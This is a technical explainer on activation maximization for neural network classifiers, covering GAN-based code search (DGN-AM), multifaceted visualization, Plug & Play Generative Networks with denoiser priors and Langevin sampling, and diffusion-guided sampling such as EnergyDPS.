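In *GAN-based Generation and Automatic Selection of Explanations for Neural Networks*, Mishra, Stoller and colleagues (2019) use the density of the code in their objective because they assume that, for a well-trained generator, it is approximately proportional to the density of the input. The tanh decoder is a counterexample. If the data follow the distribution of tanh(3z), the decoder reproduces them perfectly, yet the two densities still rank the inputs in opposite orders, so better training would not remove the difference.

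Image decoders usually have far fewer code entries than pixels, so J is not square and has no determinant. Krusinga and colleagues use the formula

p_x(g(z)) = p_z(z) / √det(JᵀJ),

which measures density along the surface of images that the generator can produce. For the distractor-only decoder, JᵀJ = 2² + 2² = 8, so the density along its line is the density of the code divided by about 2.83. The formula requires that different codes give different images. If J has some singular values of zero, meaning that certain changes to the code leave the image unchanged, *Latent Geometry and Memorization in Generative Models* (2017) divides by the product of the others instead. According to *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024), the resulting density is defined only on the decoder's surface.

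Searching for the most probable input instead of the most probable code would mean subtracting ½ log det(JᵀJ) from the objective, where J is the generator's Jacobian. Each step would then need all of J and its derivatives, which takes a lot of computation for a large generator.

The correction might not improve the pictures either. Krusinga and colleagues computed densities for images from a GAN trained on MNIST and trained another network to predict the density of any image. The test digits with the highest predicted density were all 1s, even when the researchers removed every 1 from the training data. They argue that these densities are largely accurate, because the 1s in MNIST are very similar to one another. The images ranked as typical and unusual matched their intuitions better when they estimated the density of the images' codes instead.

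High-density images are not always overly simple, however. When another GAN generated birds from a caption, the images with the highest density looked typical and those with the lowest looked strange. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) likewise describes polarity sampling, which can steer a trained generator towards high-density images that are more typical and of higher quality. The penalty on the code is best understood as a way to keep the search within the range of codes for which the decoder works well, whether or not the penalty also favours probable images.

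### Three priors on handwritten digits

Montavon and colleagues compared the three priors on MNIST digits, using a three-layer classifier, a Gaussian restricted Boltzmann machine as the expert and a two-layer decoder. Only the expert and the decoder produced sharp digits, although the classifier classified every prototype with full certainty.

The L2 terms pulled the pixel search towards the class's average image x̄ and the decoder search towards the class's average code z̄.

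The two-input classifier shows how much this can matter. For the class of inputs with a positive signal, the average code is about (0.80, 0). The solution with a centred penalty is

z* = z̄ + Aᵀw/(2λ),

so λ = 5 gives (0.90, 0), which decodes to the input (0.90, 0). Decoding the average code without any search would already give (0.80, 0).

For the digits, the natural control is to decode z̄ directly. If that already produces a clean 3, the sharp prototype of a 3 is little evidence of what the classifier learned. But centring alone can't explain the sharpness, because the pixel search also had a centred penalty and its prototypes were not sharp. The expert's objective contained no class average, so its sharp digits are better evidence that the classifier had learned the shapes.

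### A generator trained to invert CaffeNet

Nguyen and colleagues introduced code-space search for large photographs in 2016 and called it Deep Generator Network Activation Maximization (DGN-AM). Their generator G was trained to invert CaffeNet. The first layers of CaffeNet serve as an encoder E, which maps a real photograph x to a code y = E(x), and G learns to reconstruct x from y alone.

They took their generators from Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016), in *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*, who trained them to minimise a weighted sum of three losses:

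- The image loss ||G(y) − x||² measures how far the reconstruction is from the photograph, pixel by pixel.
- The feature loss ||C(G(y)) − C(x)||² compares their features in a fixed network C, for which DGN-AM's generators used CaffeNet up to its fifth layer.
- The adversarial loss −log D(G(y)) is small when a discriminator classifies the reconstruction as a real photograph.

Each loss compensates for a weakness of the others. A code does not record the exact position of every detail, so a generator trained on the image loss alone averages the possible positions and produces a blur. Dosovitskiy and Brox illustrate this with a pattern of black and white stripes. Its Euclidean distance to a uniform grey image is half its distance to a copy shifted by one stripe, although the shifted copy looks much more like the original.

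The feature loss tolerates such shifts, but many unnatural images have the same features as a photograph, and without the adversarial loss the reconstructions were very noisy. With only the image and adversarial losses, the reconstructions were sharp but did not show the original objects. Without the image loss, the method still worked well but left artefacts at the borders, and training was less stable.

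Dosovitskiy and Brox also measured reconstruction errors relative to the average distance between two different test images. For codes from fc6, CaffeNet's first fully connected layer, the image loss alone gave an error of 46% in pixels and 79% in features. The sharper reconstructions from all three losses together had errors of 55% and 48%, so they were further from the photographs in pixels but closer in the features that CaffeNet computes.

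The fc6 generator takes 4,096 numbers as input and passes them through three fully connected layers. It arranges the result as a 4 × 4 grid with 256 channels, then doubles the width and height six times to reach 256 × 256 pixels.

### Searching over CaffeNet codes

DGN-AM starts from a random code and changes it to maximise

Φ_h(G(y)) − λ||y||.

Here Φ_h is the activation of the chosen neuron, which for a class is its logit, and λ is 0.005. Nguyen and colleagues write the penalty with the norm of the code rather than its square, so the penalty's gradient has a constant length of 0.005. The gradient of a squared penalty would grow with the length of the code. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* describes the same method with an update that multiplies the code by 1 − λ at each step, which corresponds to a squared penalty.

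The program also clips each entry of the code to the range [0, 3σ], where σ is that entry's standard deviation across the codes of ImageNet validation images. The lower limit is 0 because the codes come from layers with rectified linear units, which never output negative values. Nguyen and colleagues report that clipping substantially improved the images.

Clipping matters because this generator, unlike the decoder in Montavon and colleagues' formulation, was trained without imposing a Gaussian or other simple distribution on the codes, so the L2 penalty does not measure how probable a code is. Nguyen and colleagues therefore describe their generators as close to, but not quite, true generative models, because they have no natural sampling procedure.

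The limits keep each entry within a normal range but don't restrict which values occur together. A code with high but acceptable values for both fur and windscreen features satisfies the limits, although few photographs contain both. Learned models of the codes later replaced these limits.

### Why fully connected codes give whole objects

Nguyen and colleagues compared generators that invert layers 3, 5, 6 and 7 of CaffeNet. They chose the search settings for each generator by judging how the images looked. Codes from the convolutional layers 3 and 5 typically produced many repeated fragments of an object. Codes from the fully connected layers 6 and 7 produced much more coherent objects, and layer 6 gave the best images.

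The order is reversed for reconstruction, where generators reproduce real photographs more accurately from lower layers, whose codes retain more detail. Reconstruction starts from a code that already describes a coherent scene, while activation maximization has to build the whole code from scratch.

Nguyen and colleagues offer two compatible explanations. First, each entry of a convolutional code describes only a small region of the image, so the search must adjust many regions separately, and nothing determines whether the image should contain one robin or four. An entry of a fully connected code draws on the whole image and can represent the number, size or position of objects. Second, convolutional codes have many more entries, which may make good codes harder to find.

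The matrix JJᵀ makes the first explanation more precise. In a convolutional code, each entry affects a limited region of the output, so JJᵀ mostly links nearby pixels. In a fully connected code, one entry can change the entire picture, so a gradient at the robin's beak also changes its tail.

The prototypes of many classes showed a single object with realistic colours, such as a table lamp with a shade and a base. Nguyen and colleagues checked whether the method had copied training images by comparing prototypes with the nearest training images of the same class, measured in pixels and in the features of each of CaffeNet's eight layers. They found no evidence of memorisation. They also applied the generator to networks trained on altered images, to test whether it was imposing realistic structure.

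The images show coherent objects but vary little. When Nguyen and colleagues reproduced the method in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, different random starting codes often led to the same kind of image. Prototypes of "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, were nearly always close-ups of one or a few flowers against a green background. They resembled the real photographs that most strongly activated the neuron, whereas randomly chosen cardoon photographs were much more diverse.

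Activating a second neuron at the same time can reveal other kinds of image that activate the first. Maximising "American lobster" and "candles" together produced an image of people eating lobster from a plate, and "prison" and "candles" produced a prison at night. Nguyen and colleagues produced about 30 different images that activated the output for "brambling", a small bird, by pairing it with other classes.

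### Other datasets and architectures

A generator takes a long time to train, so Nguyen and colleagues tested whether one trained on ImageNet photographs could be used to study other networks. They first applied it to an AlexNet trained on MIT Places, which contains 2.5 million photographs in 205 scene categories. This network had almost the same architecture as the encoder, CaffeNet, which is a minor variant of AlexNet. The prototypes were clear, even for scenes that were not classes in the generator's training data, such as ballrooms and jail cells.

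The images were less sharp for a network that classified video frames into 101 human activities. This network had a heavily modified architecture, and its training videos showed people in action instead of mostly single objects, so it is unclear which difference caused the loss of sharpness.

Comparing three networks all trained on ImageNet controls for training data. The images were best for CaffeNet, worse for the 22-layer GoogLeNet and worst for the 50-layer ResNet, although both deeper networks were accurate classifiers. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that image quality falls as the architecture becomes less like the encoder's, but also that depth may impair the gradient before it reaches the code. Training a generator to invert ResNet would help separate these explanations. If its ResNet prototypes were still poor, depth would be the more likely cause.

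The encoder's own architecture plausibly has an advantage because the generator approximately inverts the encoder, CaffeNet. If the inversion were perfect, running the generated image back through the encoder would return the original code, so E(G(y)) = y. The class logit would then depend on the fc6 code only through CaffeNet's last two layers, making the search much simpler than one through a long, unrelated network. Because the inversion is only approximate, this can explain only part of the advantage.

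This decline means that a poor ResNet prototype next to a good CaffeNet prototype is not evidence that ResNet has learned less about the class, because the generator is better suited to CaffeNet.

Within one architecture, the prototypes did reflect how well a network had learned. Nguyen and colleagues trained one CaffeNet on 10% of ImageNet and another on 25% until both classified all their training images correctly. On new images, they were only 20.2% and 31.5% accurate, compared with 57.4% for the network trained on all the data. The overfitted networks' prototypes were recognisable but worse. Early in ordinary training, a prototype for "swimming trunks" showed people against a blue ocean, but after about 300,000 steps it showed the clothing itself.

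This relationship did not hold for individual classes. The outputs with the lowest accuracy still had clear prototypes, probably because the network had learned what closely related classes such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses" look like but confused them with each other.

The generator also worked for hidden units. In the fifth layer of the MIT Places network, the prototypes generally agreed with the labels people had given to the image regions that most activated each unit. For one unit labelled a television screen detector, the synthetic images also showed people on the screens. However, DGN-AM rendered the faces of people and animals poorly.

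Nguyen and colleagues synthesised 160-frame videos for a network that recognises activities. Successive frames did not follow one another smoothly, which suggested that the network made little use of their order. They confirmed this by shuffling the frames of real videos, which barely changed the network's classifications.

### Later generators

Mishra and colleagues used a standard GAN with a 128-entry Gaussian code to study a network that detects singing in music. They trained the generator on pop songs, independently of the detector, so it did not have to share the detector's architecture. The generator produces a spectrogram, an array that shows the energy at each frequency over time, covering 1.6 seconds of audio. The search maximised

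f(g(z)) + λ log p_z(z),

where f is the detector's logit. When they maximised the probability itself, it reached 0 or 1 after a few steps and its gradient vanished.

They also replaced selection by eye with a numerical criterion. For each of 27 combinations of step size, number of steps and λ, they made 50 spectrograms and compared the detector's responses with its 50 highest responses to real excerpts. If the two sets of responses have means μ₁ and μ₂ and variances v₁ and v₂, the distance is

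D = (μ₁ − μ₂)² + v₁ + v₂ − 2√(v₁v₂).

For example, means of 6 and 5 and variances of 1 and 4 give D = 1 + 1 + 4 − 4 = 2. The criterion rejects responses that are too low or far higher than any real excerpt produces.

The worst combination gave almost empty spectrograms with responses of up to 78 and peak energies about ten times those of real music. A decoder therefore doesn't guarantee a realistic result, because the search can leave the range of codes the decoder handled in training. The best combination made only small changes to the random starting spectrogram. Most of such a result comes from the random code, so the informative part is the difference between the starting and final spectrograms. Maximising the detector's output produced vocal characteristics in the results, but minimising it did not.

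Li, Mai and colleagues (2019), in *A cost-effective method for improving and re-purposing large, pre-trained GANs*, used BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet with class labels. It takes a random code z and a class embedding c, a vector of 128 numbers that specifies what to draw. They kept the generator fixed and searched for the embedding that maximises

E_z[log P(ω_c|G(c, z))].

The average is over random codes, so the search must find an embedding that gives the right class for many values of z. The result is a set of images instead of one prototype. The search used 20 random codes at a time, drew new ones every 20 steps and stopped after 200 steps.

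Their main aim was to repair the generator. BigGAN's original embedding for "window screen" produced similar, unrecognisable patterns, while the embedding found by the search produced varied, recognisable screens. The search also extended the generator to scenes outside its training classes. Guided by a classifier trained on the Places365 scene dataset, it found an embedding for "hotel room" that produced bedrooms with lamps and windows. The nearest ImageNet class was "quilt". Across 50 scene classes, the classifier recognised 49% of the new images, compared with 17% for the nearest ImageNet classes.

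These images show how much a generator can do without retraining, but they reveal little about the classifier. Li and colleagues tried four ImageNet classifiers, including AlexNet, ResNet-50 and a ResNet-50 trained to resist noise. They found no substantial differences between the resulting images, although those made with Inception-v3 had better FID scores. They chose AlexNet because it was the fastest. The similarity between the images is convenient for repairing a generator, but prototypes that look much the same for four networks can't show how those networks differ.

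*Visualizing Transfer Learning* (2020) used the StyleGAN2 generator to study the top convolutional layer of a classifier trained on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. It cautions that an image from such a search shows only one facet of a channel, because units in higher layers probably respond to several kinds of input.

The decoder can be a 3D renderer instead of a neural network. A renderer is a program that computes a picture from the shapes, surfaces and lights in a scene, and Nguyen and colleagues describe searches over its settings in their survey. An investigator can then vary only the lighting, which is seldom possible with a code from a GAN.

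## Sampling many inputs with a denoiser as the prior

A class can contain several kinds of image, and a single prototype clearly shows at most one of them. The training photographs of "grocery store", for example, include rows of fruit, a cashier and a shop front seen from the car park. Repeating the search from other random images or codes often doesn't help, because the runs tend to end at the same kind of image, as DGN-AM's did for "cardoon".

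A single search can also mix several kinds in one image. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) suggest this happens because the objective for "bell pepper" doesn't specify which kind of pepper to draw, so different regions of the image can develop into pieces of different kinds. They call each kind a facet, and their method starts a separate search for each one.

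### Starting from cluster averages

For a class output, the method uses all of the roughly 1,300 training photographs in the class:

1. Run each photograph through CaffeNet and record its code, the 4,096 activations of the fully connected layer fc7.
2. Reduce each code to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the codes vary most.
3. Place the codes in a plane with t-SNE, a method that puts similar codes close together.
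4. Divide the points into ten clusters with the k-means algorithm.
5. For each cluster, average the 15 photographs nearest to its centre.
6. Run activation maximization on the pixels from each average image, with total variation and random shifts as priors.

The images for "bell pepper" included a single red pepper on a white background, a group of red peppers, and green peppers on the plant. Those for "movie theater" showed rows of seats and the outside of the building. CaffeNet ranked "fig" or "custard apple" first and "grocery store" second for some of the "grocery store" images, which is reasonable because many photographs in that class show only produce.

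Nguyen and colleagues clustered the 1,000 validation images that most activated a given hidden unit. Units in the first two layers had no noticeably different facets, but the differences grew from the third layer upwards. One unit in layer fc6 produced a blend of a turtle and a scuba diver, and the photographs that activated it most also included whales and sharks. The unit may respond to anything underwater, or the clustering may have failed to separate several kinds of image.

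The average image supplies some of a facet's colours and layout, but the search does not always preserve the content of its starting image. A search that started from a photograph of a stuffed or cut-open pepper produced a whole one. The network may ignore the stuffing, or whole peppers may be easier for the search to reach. For one hidden unit, searches that started from a photocopier and a truck both ended at a yellow dog. An investigator also has to choose the number of clusters by hand.

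### The mode and a typical sample

Another way to show the variety in a class is to draw many inputs at random from its distribution, p(x|ω_c), instead of searching for the most probable input, the mode. When inputs have many dimensions, the mode may be unlike almost every sample.

When a code has 4,096 independent standard Gaussian entries, its samples lie far from the mode at the origin, as with the 3,072-dimensional Gaussian considered earlier. Each squared entry averages 1, so the squared norm averages 4,096 and a typical sample has a norm of about √4,096 = 64. The norm's standard deviation is about 0.7, so nearly all samples lie between 62 and 66 units from the origin.

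A thin shell at distance 64 has about e²⁸³⁸ times the volume of an equally thin one at distance 32. The density at 64 is lower by a factor of e¹⁵³⁶, but the extra volume far outweighs this.

### The Langevin update

Langevin dynamics is a method of drawing samples that needs only the score function. It repeats the update

x ← x + δ∇log p(x) + √(2δ) z,

where δ is a small step size and z is a fresh vector of standard Gaussian noise. *Improved Techniques for Training Score-Based Generative Models* (2020) describes this as noisy gradient ascent on the log-density.

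The noise keeps the samples away from the mode. For the Gaussian code with 4,096 entries, the score function is −x, so the gradient step multiplies the code by 1 − δ and lowers its squared norm by about 2δ||x||². The noise raises the squared norm by 2δ × 4,096 on average. The two effects cancel when ||x||² = 4,096, so the norm stays near 64, as it is for typical samples.

In *Plug & Play Generative Networks* (PPGN), Nguyen and colleagues use this method to sample from p(x|ω_c). They follow the same two gradients as a search with an expert, but give each one its own multiplier and add noise:

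x ← x + ε₁∇log p(x) + ε₂∇log p(ω_c|x) + N(0, ε₃²).

The ε₁ term is the prior step, and the ε₂ term is the class step. The last term is Gaussian noise with standard deviation ε₃, which helps the chain reach different images.

Earlier forms of activation maximization are special cases of this update. Setting (ε₁, ε₂, ε₃) to (0, 1, 0) leaves only the class step, which is unconstrained activation maximization. With a Gaussian p(x) centred on the origin and its constants absorbed into λ, the setting (λ, 1, 0) gives

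x ← (1 − λ)x + ∇log p(ω_c|x),

which is activation maximization with an L2 penalty. Neither case adds noise, so only a different starting point can lead to a different result. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues swap the meanings of ε₁ and ε₂, so the same two cases appear there as (1, 0, 0) and (1, λ, 0).

The two-input classifier, with x₁ = s + d, x₂ = d and weights (1, −1), shows what samples can add to a prototype. With the exact Gaussian expert and the raw score as the target, the search found the prototype (1, 0), which doesn't show that the classifier uses x₂. Sampling from the same objective gives a signal s with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and a distractor d with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Typical samples include (3, 2) and (−1, −2). About a third of the samples have a negative x₁, so the classifier doesn't require a high x₁. For the worse classifier with weights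 (1, 0), only about 1% of samples have a negative x₁.

### Estimating the score function with a denoiser

The update needs ∇log p(x), and a denoising autoencoder can estimate it without computing p(x). To train one, researchers add Gaussian noise of variance σ² to each training image and teach a network R to recover the original, with the squared error as the loss. The estimate is then

∇log p(x) ≈ (R(x) − x)/σ².

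The best possible R returns the average of the clean images that could have produced its noisy input, weighted by how probable each one is. The correction R(x) − x points toward higher density because more of the weight lies in that direction.

For a single number with a standard Gaussian distribution, the score function at x = 2 is −2. If the noise has variance 0.01, the best denoiser maps 2 to about 1.980, and dividing the change by the variance gives an estimate of −0.0198/0.01 = −1.98. If the noise has variance 1, the best denoiser maps 2 to 1, and the estimate is −1.

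*What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution* (Alain and Bengio, 2012) proved that the estimate becomes exact for an ideal denoiser as σ approaches zero. *Generalized Denoising Auto-Encoders as Generative Models* (2013) credits Vincent (2011) with an earlier result for a particular kind of autoencoder. *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution* (Song and Ermon, 2019) explains that with a larger σ, the denoiser gives the score function of the data distribution blurred by the noise.

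In the two-input example, this blurring adds σ² to the variance of each input and changes the prototype from (1, 0) to (1 + σ², −σ²). With σ² = 0.1 the prototype is (1.1, −0.1), and with σ² = 1 it is (2, −1). The noise weakens the correlation between the inputs, so part of the classifier's filter reappears in the prototype.

Alain and Bengio point out a different problem with making σ very small. The denoiser is then never trained on inputs far from the data, so it may give poor directions there and even create false peaks. A chain that starts from random pixels has to cross these regions.

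### The PPGN variants

Nguyen and colleagues tried four learned priors. They absorbed σ² into ε₁, so the prior step is ε₁(R(x) − x) for images, or ε₁(R(h) − h) for codes h. They judged the chains mainly by looking at the images and at how readily each chain moved between different kinds of image (its mixing).

| Variant | Denoiser | (ε₁, ε₂, ε₃) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPGN-x | Network for pixels | (1, 10⁵, 25.6) | Blurry images, very slow mixing |
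| PPGN-h | Separate network for codes | (10⁻⁵, 1, 10⁻⁵) | Images similar to DGN-AM's |
| Joint PPGN-h | Generator and encoder, trained with noise | ε₁ = 10⁻⁵, ε₂ = 1, noise in three places | Fastest mixing, better images |
| Noiseless Joint PPGN-h | Generator and encoder, trained without noise | (10⁻⁵, 1, 10⁻¹⁷) | Best images, slightly slower mixing |

PPGN-x works directly on pixels. Its denoiser is a four-layer convolutional network trained on ImageNet photographs with noise of standard deviation 25.6. The images grew blurrier as the chain continued and changed only slightly over hundreds of steps.

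The other three variants start from DGN-AM and search over its 4,096-entry code, here called h. With a constant step size and a long chain, DGN-AM kept producing much the same image. PPGN-h adds a learned prior on the code:

h ← h + ε₁(R(h) − h) + ε₂∇_h log p(ω_c|G(h)) + N(0, ε₃²).

PPGN-h's denoiser R is a fully connected network whose layers narrow from 4,096 units to 500 and then widen again. The researchers trained it with noise of standard deviation 1, about 10% of the average activation in the code. PPGN-h mixed faster than PPGN-x, but its images were no better or more varied than DGN-AM's. The researchers suspect that the denoiser had learned a poor model of the codes.

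Joint PPGN-h therefore makes the code pass through an image. The generator G decodes h into an image, and the encoder E turns that image back into a code, so R(h) = E(G(h)). The researchers kept the encoder fixed and retrained the generator with noise on the code, the image and the activations of the intermediate layer pool5. They also added a loss that penalises errors in recovering the code. When sampling, they added noise in the same three places. This variant mixed much faster than DGN-AM and PPGN-h and gave better images.

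They then removed the noise and the loss on the code from training, which left only the image, pool5 and adversarial losses. This model, Noiseless Joint PPGN-h, gave the best images, and they used it for their main experiments. It differs from their version of DGN-AM only in the prior step, so comparing the two isolates that step's effect. With ε₁ = 0, a chain for "planetarium" stayed at one building. With a small ε₁ it moved from one planetarium to another, and with a large ε₁ it drifted to generic images that no longer showed planetariums.

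The prior step is useful, but in the noiseless variant it has no proven connection to the score function. Alain and Bengio's result applies to a network trained to remove noise, and this generator wasn't. If G inverted E perfectly, the prior step would be zero for every code that E can produce. In practice, the step changes whatever part of the code is lost when G decodes it and E encodes the resulting image. The generator was also robust to noise of up to 20% of the average activation, so it may turn an unusual code into a realistic image.

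### Measured diversity and a face detector

In their supplement, Nguyen and colleagues compare PPGN with AC-GAN, an earlier generator trained with class labels. Inception accuracy is the share of images that the separate Inception classifier assigns to the intended class. The Inception score is higher when images are both recognisable and varied. MS-SSIM measures how similar images of the same class are, so a lower value means more diversity. The last column gives the number of classes whose images are more diverse than those of the least diverse real ImageNet class.

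| Images | Width in pixels | Inception accuracy | Inception score | MS-SSIM | Classes out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 256 | 76.1% | 210.4 | 0.10 | 999 |
| PPGN | 256 | 59.6% | 60.6 | 0.23 | 829 |
| PPGN, reduced | 128 | 54.8% | 47.7 | 0.25 | 770 |
| AC-GAN | 128 | 10.1% | – | – | 847 |

PPGN's images were far more recognisable than AC-GAN's but not more diverse, and at the same size PPGN passed the diversity test for fewer classes. Both fell well short of real photographs. The table has no row for PPGN's predecessor, DGN-AM, so the evidence that PPGN's images are more diverse than DGN-AM's comes from looking at them.

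To sample images of "volcano", for example, the researchers ran ten chains of 200 steps each, discarded images with a class probability below 0.97 and inspected 400 of the rest. They found dormant and erupting volcanoes, single and double peaks, forests, glaciers and skies from midday to night.

The same procedure can reveal unexpected facets of a hidden unit. Unit 196 in the fifth convolutional layer of AlexNet was known as a face detector. The PPGN images for it showed human faces from several angles, dog faces and masks, but also houses whose windows resembled eye sockets. A dataset search might have missed the houses if the top-ranked images were all faces. Testing the unit on real photographs of such houses would show whether it responds to them or only to the generator's versions.

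Like DGN-AM, PPGN can use other networks in place of the classifier, including one trained on scenes. The images were worse with a captioning network, and some were fooling images. A learned prior had reduced that problem but not eliminated it.

### What the chain samples from

Nguyen and colleagues found that separate multipliers gave a better trade-off between quality and diversity, but this choice changes the distribution that the chain samples from. In the Langevin update, noise of variance ε₃² has to accompany a gradient step of size ε₃²/2. If the steps are small, the PPGN update therefore samples from a density proportional to

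p(x)ᵃ p(ω_c|x)ᵇ, where a = 2ε₁/ε₃² and b = 2ε₂/ε₃².

This equals p(x|ω_c) only if a and b are both 1. The two-input classifier, with the raw score as the target, shows what happens otherwise (each entry gives the mean and standard deviation):

| ε₁ | ε₂ | ε₃ | Signal in the samples | Distractor in the samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.1 | 1 ± 1 | 0 ± 2 |
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 1 ± 0.1 | 0 ± 0.2 |
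| 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 10 ± 1 | 0 ± 2 |

Reducing the noise tenfold gathers the samples around the prototype, and increasing the class step tenfold moves the signal to a value real inputs almost never reach.

PPGN's settings are much further from the matched ones. In PPGN-h, a is about 200,000 and b is about 20 billion. Its steps are too large for the formula to be accurate, but powers this large put almost all the probability near the highest peaks, so the method is closer to optimisation than sampling. The noiseless variant uses a standard deviation of 10⁻¹⁷. Even in double-precision arithmetic, adding 10⁻¹⁷ to 1 gives exactly 1, so the noise can have almost no direct effect. The variety in its images must come mostly from different starting codes and from gradient steps that never settle. Raising the noise often made the images worse and did not necessarily make the chain mix faster.

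Langevin dynamics with finite steps also samples from a slightly wrong distribution when the gradient and noise are matched. For a standard Gaussian and δ = 0.5, the samples have a variance of 1.33 instead of 1. The Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm corrects this by comparing each proposed input with the current one and sometimes rejecting the move. The comparison requires the ratio of their densities, which a denoiser does not give directly. Alain and Bengio approximated the ratio by summing the estimated score function along a line between the two inputs. PPGN accepts every step without making the comparison.

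A further difficulty is that a denoiser's corrections need not be the gradient of any log-density. Laumont, De Bortoli and colleagues (2021) note in *Bayesian imaging using Plug & Play priors* that earlier methods of this kind sometimes failed to converge. They proved that a version without a rejection step converges under certain conditions on the denoiser. But their method ties the noise to the step size, so the proof does not cover PPGN's settings.

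Even with an exact score function, a chain may sample the varieties within a class in the wrong proportions. Suppose 20% of bell peppers are red and 80% are green, with no images in between. Near the red peppers, log p(x) = log 0.2 + log p_red(x). The constant log 0.2 has zero gradient, so the update doesn't depend on how common red peppers are. Song and Ermon ran Langevin dynamics with exact gradients on two well-separated Gaussians, which held one-fifth and four-fifths of the data, and got the wrong proportions. In theory a chain would eventually cross between the two, but *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that this becomes prohibitively slow as the number of dimensions grows.

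Song and Ermon addressed this by training one network to estimate the score function at many noise levels. Sampling starts with heavy noise, which blurs the separate groups into one another. *Generative Models* (2026) points out that heavy noise also distorts the data, so sampling then reduces the noise in stages. Diffusion models likewise replace the single denoiser with one that works across a range of noise levels.

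## Diffusion models as the prior

A diffusion model's denoiser can handle any amount of noise, so the model can start from pure noise and remove it gradually until an image remains. Activation maximization can use such a model as its prior by pushing the image towards a higher target score at each denoising step.

### Denoising at many noise levels

To train a diffusion model, researchers take a clean image x₀, choose a noise level t at random, and mix the image with Gaussian noise ε:

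x_t = √a_t x₀ + √(1 − a_t) ε.

The number a_t is close to 1 at the lowest noise level and close to 0 at the highest. The network takes x_t and t and outputs x̂₀, an estimate of the clean image. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022) describes Imagen, a text-to-image generator trained to minimise the squared error of this estimate, weighted by noise level.

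As with a single denoiser, the estimate also gives the score function, here for the distribution p_t of images at noise level t:

∇log p_t(x_t) ≈ (√a_t x̂₀ − x_t)/(1 − a_t).

For example, if a_t is 0.5 and the network estimates a clean value of 0.42 for a noisy pixel with the value 0.6, the score function at that pixel is (√0.5 × 0.42 − 0.6)/0.5 ≈ −0.6.

Sampling starts from pure noise at the highest noise level. At each step, the network estimates the clean image. The program then mixes this estimate with the current image and adds a little fresh noise, which produces an image at the next lower noise level.

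### Guidance from another network

To draw images of a class ω_c, the sampler needs the score function of the noisy images in that class. Bayes' rule splits it into two parts, as it did for an expert:

∇log p_t(x_t|ω_c) = ∇log p_t(x_t) + ∇log p_t(ω_c|x_t).

The diffusion model supplies the first part and a classifier supplies the second. *Lecture Notes in Probabilistic Diffusion Models* (2023) introduces this method as classifier guidance, which steers a generator with an external classifier. Classifier guidance tends to improve image quality and reduce diversity.

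The second part is the gradient of the class probability given the noisy image x_t. If the classifier was trained on ordinary photographs, this gradient is unreliable in the early steps, because x_t is then almost pure noise and unlike anything in the training data. Image generators can use a classifier trained on noisy images instead, but activation maximization aims to study one particular network with fixed weights. A new classifier could have learned different features, and the images would then show what it responds to rather than what the original network does.

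Many text-to-image models use classifier-free guidance, which strengthens the effect of a label or caption without an external classifier. It can't replace the gradient of the studied network, because the diffusion model learned the caption's meaning from its own training data. *DiG-IN* (2023), an earlier work on visualising neurons with guided diffusion, explains classifier-free guidance in its background section.

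The other option is to give the studied network the estimate x̂₀ instead of x_t. The network needs no retraining, and its input looks more like a photograph. At high noise levels the estimate is still blurry, because it averages all the clean images that could have produced x_t.

### The closest distribution with a required activation

Guidance works for any differentiable target score, including the activation of an SAE feature. A feature's activation isn't a log-probability, though, so Bayes' rule doesn't say what distribution the sampler should aim for. Zhou and colleagues define it as the distribution q that stays closest to the natural images p while having an average activation of at least m. They measure closeness by the KL divergence,

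KL(q‖p) = E_q[log(q(x)/p(x))],

which is zero if q and p are the same and large if q often produces images that are rare under p.

The solution is

q_β(x) = p(x) exp(βs(x))/Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add to one. To see why, take any distribution q and compute its divergence from q_β:

KL(q‖q_β) = KL(q‖p) − βE_q[s(x)] + log Z.

The left side can't be negative, so KL(q‖p) is at least βE_q[s(x)] − log Z. If q meets the requirement, this is at least βm − log Z. q_β reaches that lower bound when β makes its average activation exactly m, so no other distribution that meets the requirement is closer to p.

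The average activation under q_β rises with β at a rate equal to the variance of s(x), so meeting a higher requirement takes a larger β. If natural images already meet the requirement, β is zero and q_β is p.

In the two-input classifier, the raw score equals the signal, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the data. Multiplying the density by exp(βs(x)) moves the mean of the signal to β and leaves its standard deviation and the distractor unchanged. With β = 1, the signal has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the distractor has mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Langevin dynamics with matched steps gave samples with these same means and standard deviations.

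A threshold that keeps only inputs with a signal above about 0.30 also gives an average signal of 1, but its KL divergence from p is about 0.97, compared with 0.5 for q₁. q₁'s lower divergence follows from the definition of q_β, so it supports the method only if a low KL divergence from natural images makes a feature easier to understand. Zhou and colleagues accept that realism and interpretability are different, and that a natural-image prior may miss unnatural evidence that the network uses.

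If the target score is log p(ω_c|x), the distribution becomes

q_β(x) ∝ p(x) p(ω_c|x)^β.

By Bayes' rule, this is the class-conditional density p(x|ω_c) when β = 1. A larger β favours more extreme members of the class. If the two-input classifier passes its score through the logistic function, the average signal is 0.41 for β = 1 and 1.71 for β = 10.

No value of β has this meaning for an SAE feature. Doubling all of a feature's activations and halving β gives the same distribution, so researchers have to choose how strongly the feature should respond.

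### EnergyDPS step by step

Zhou and colleagues' method, EnergyDPS, aims to sample from q_β. It adapts diffusion posterior sampling (DPS), a technique for reconstructing images from noisy or incomplete measurements, by replacing the measurements with a feature's activation. The program keeps the diffusion model and the studied network fixed and proceeds as follows:

1. Draw an image of pure Gaussian noise.
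2. Use the diffusion model to estimate the clean image x̂₀ from the current noisy image x_t.
3. Take an ordinary denoising step to get a provisional image x′ at the next lower noise level.
4. Run x̂₀ through the studied network and record the target score s(x̂₀).
5. Use backpropagation through the studied network and then the diffusion model to compute the gradient of s(x̂₀) with respect to x_t.
6. Add this gradient to the provisional image, giving x′ + ζ_tβ∇s(x̂₀), where ζ_t is a step size.
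7. Return to step 2 with the new image until no noise remains.

Each run starts from different noise, so repeated runs give a set of images instead of one prototype.

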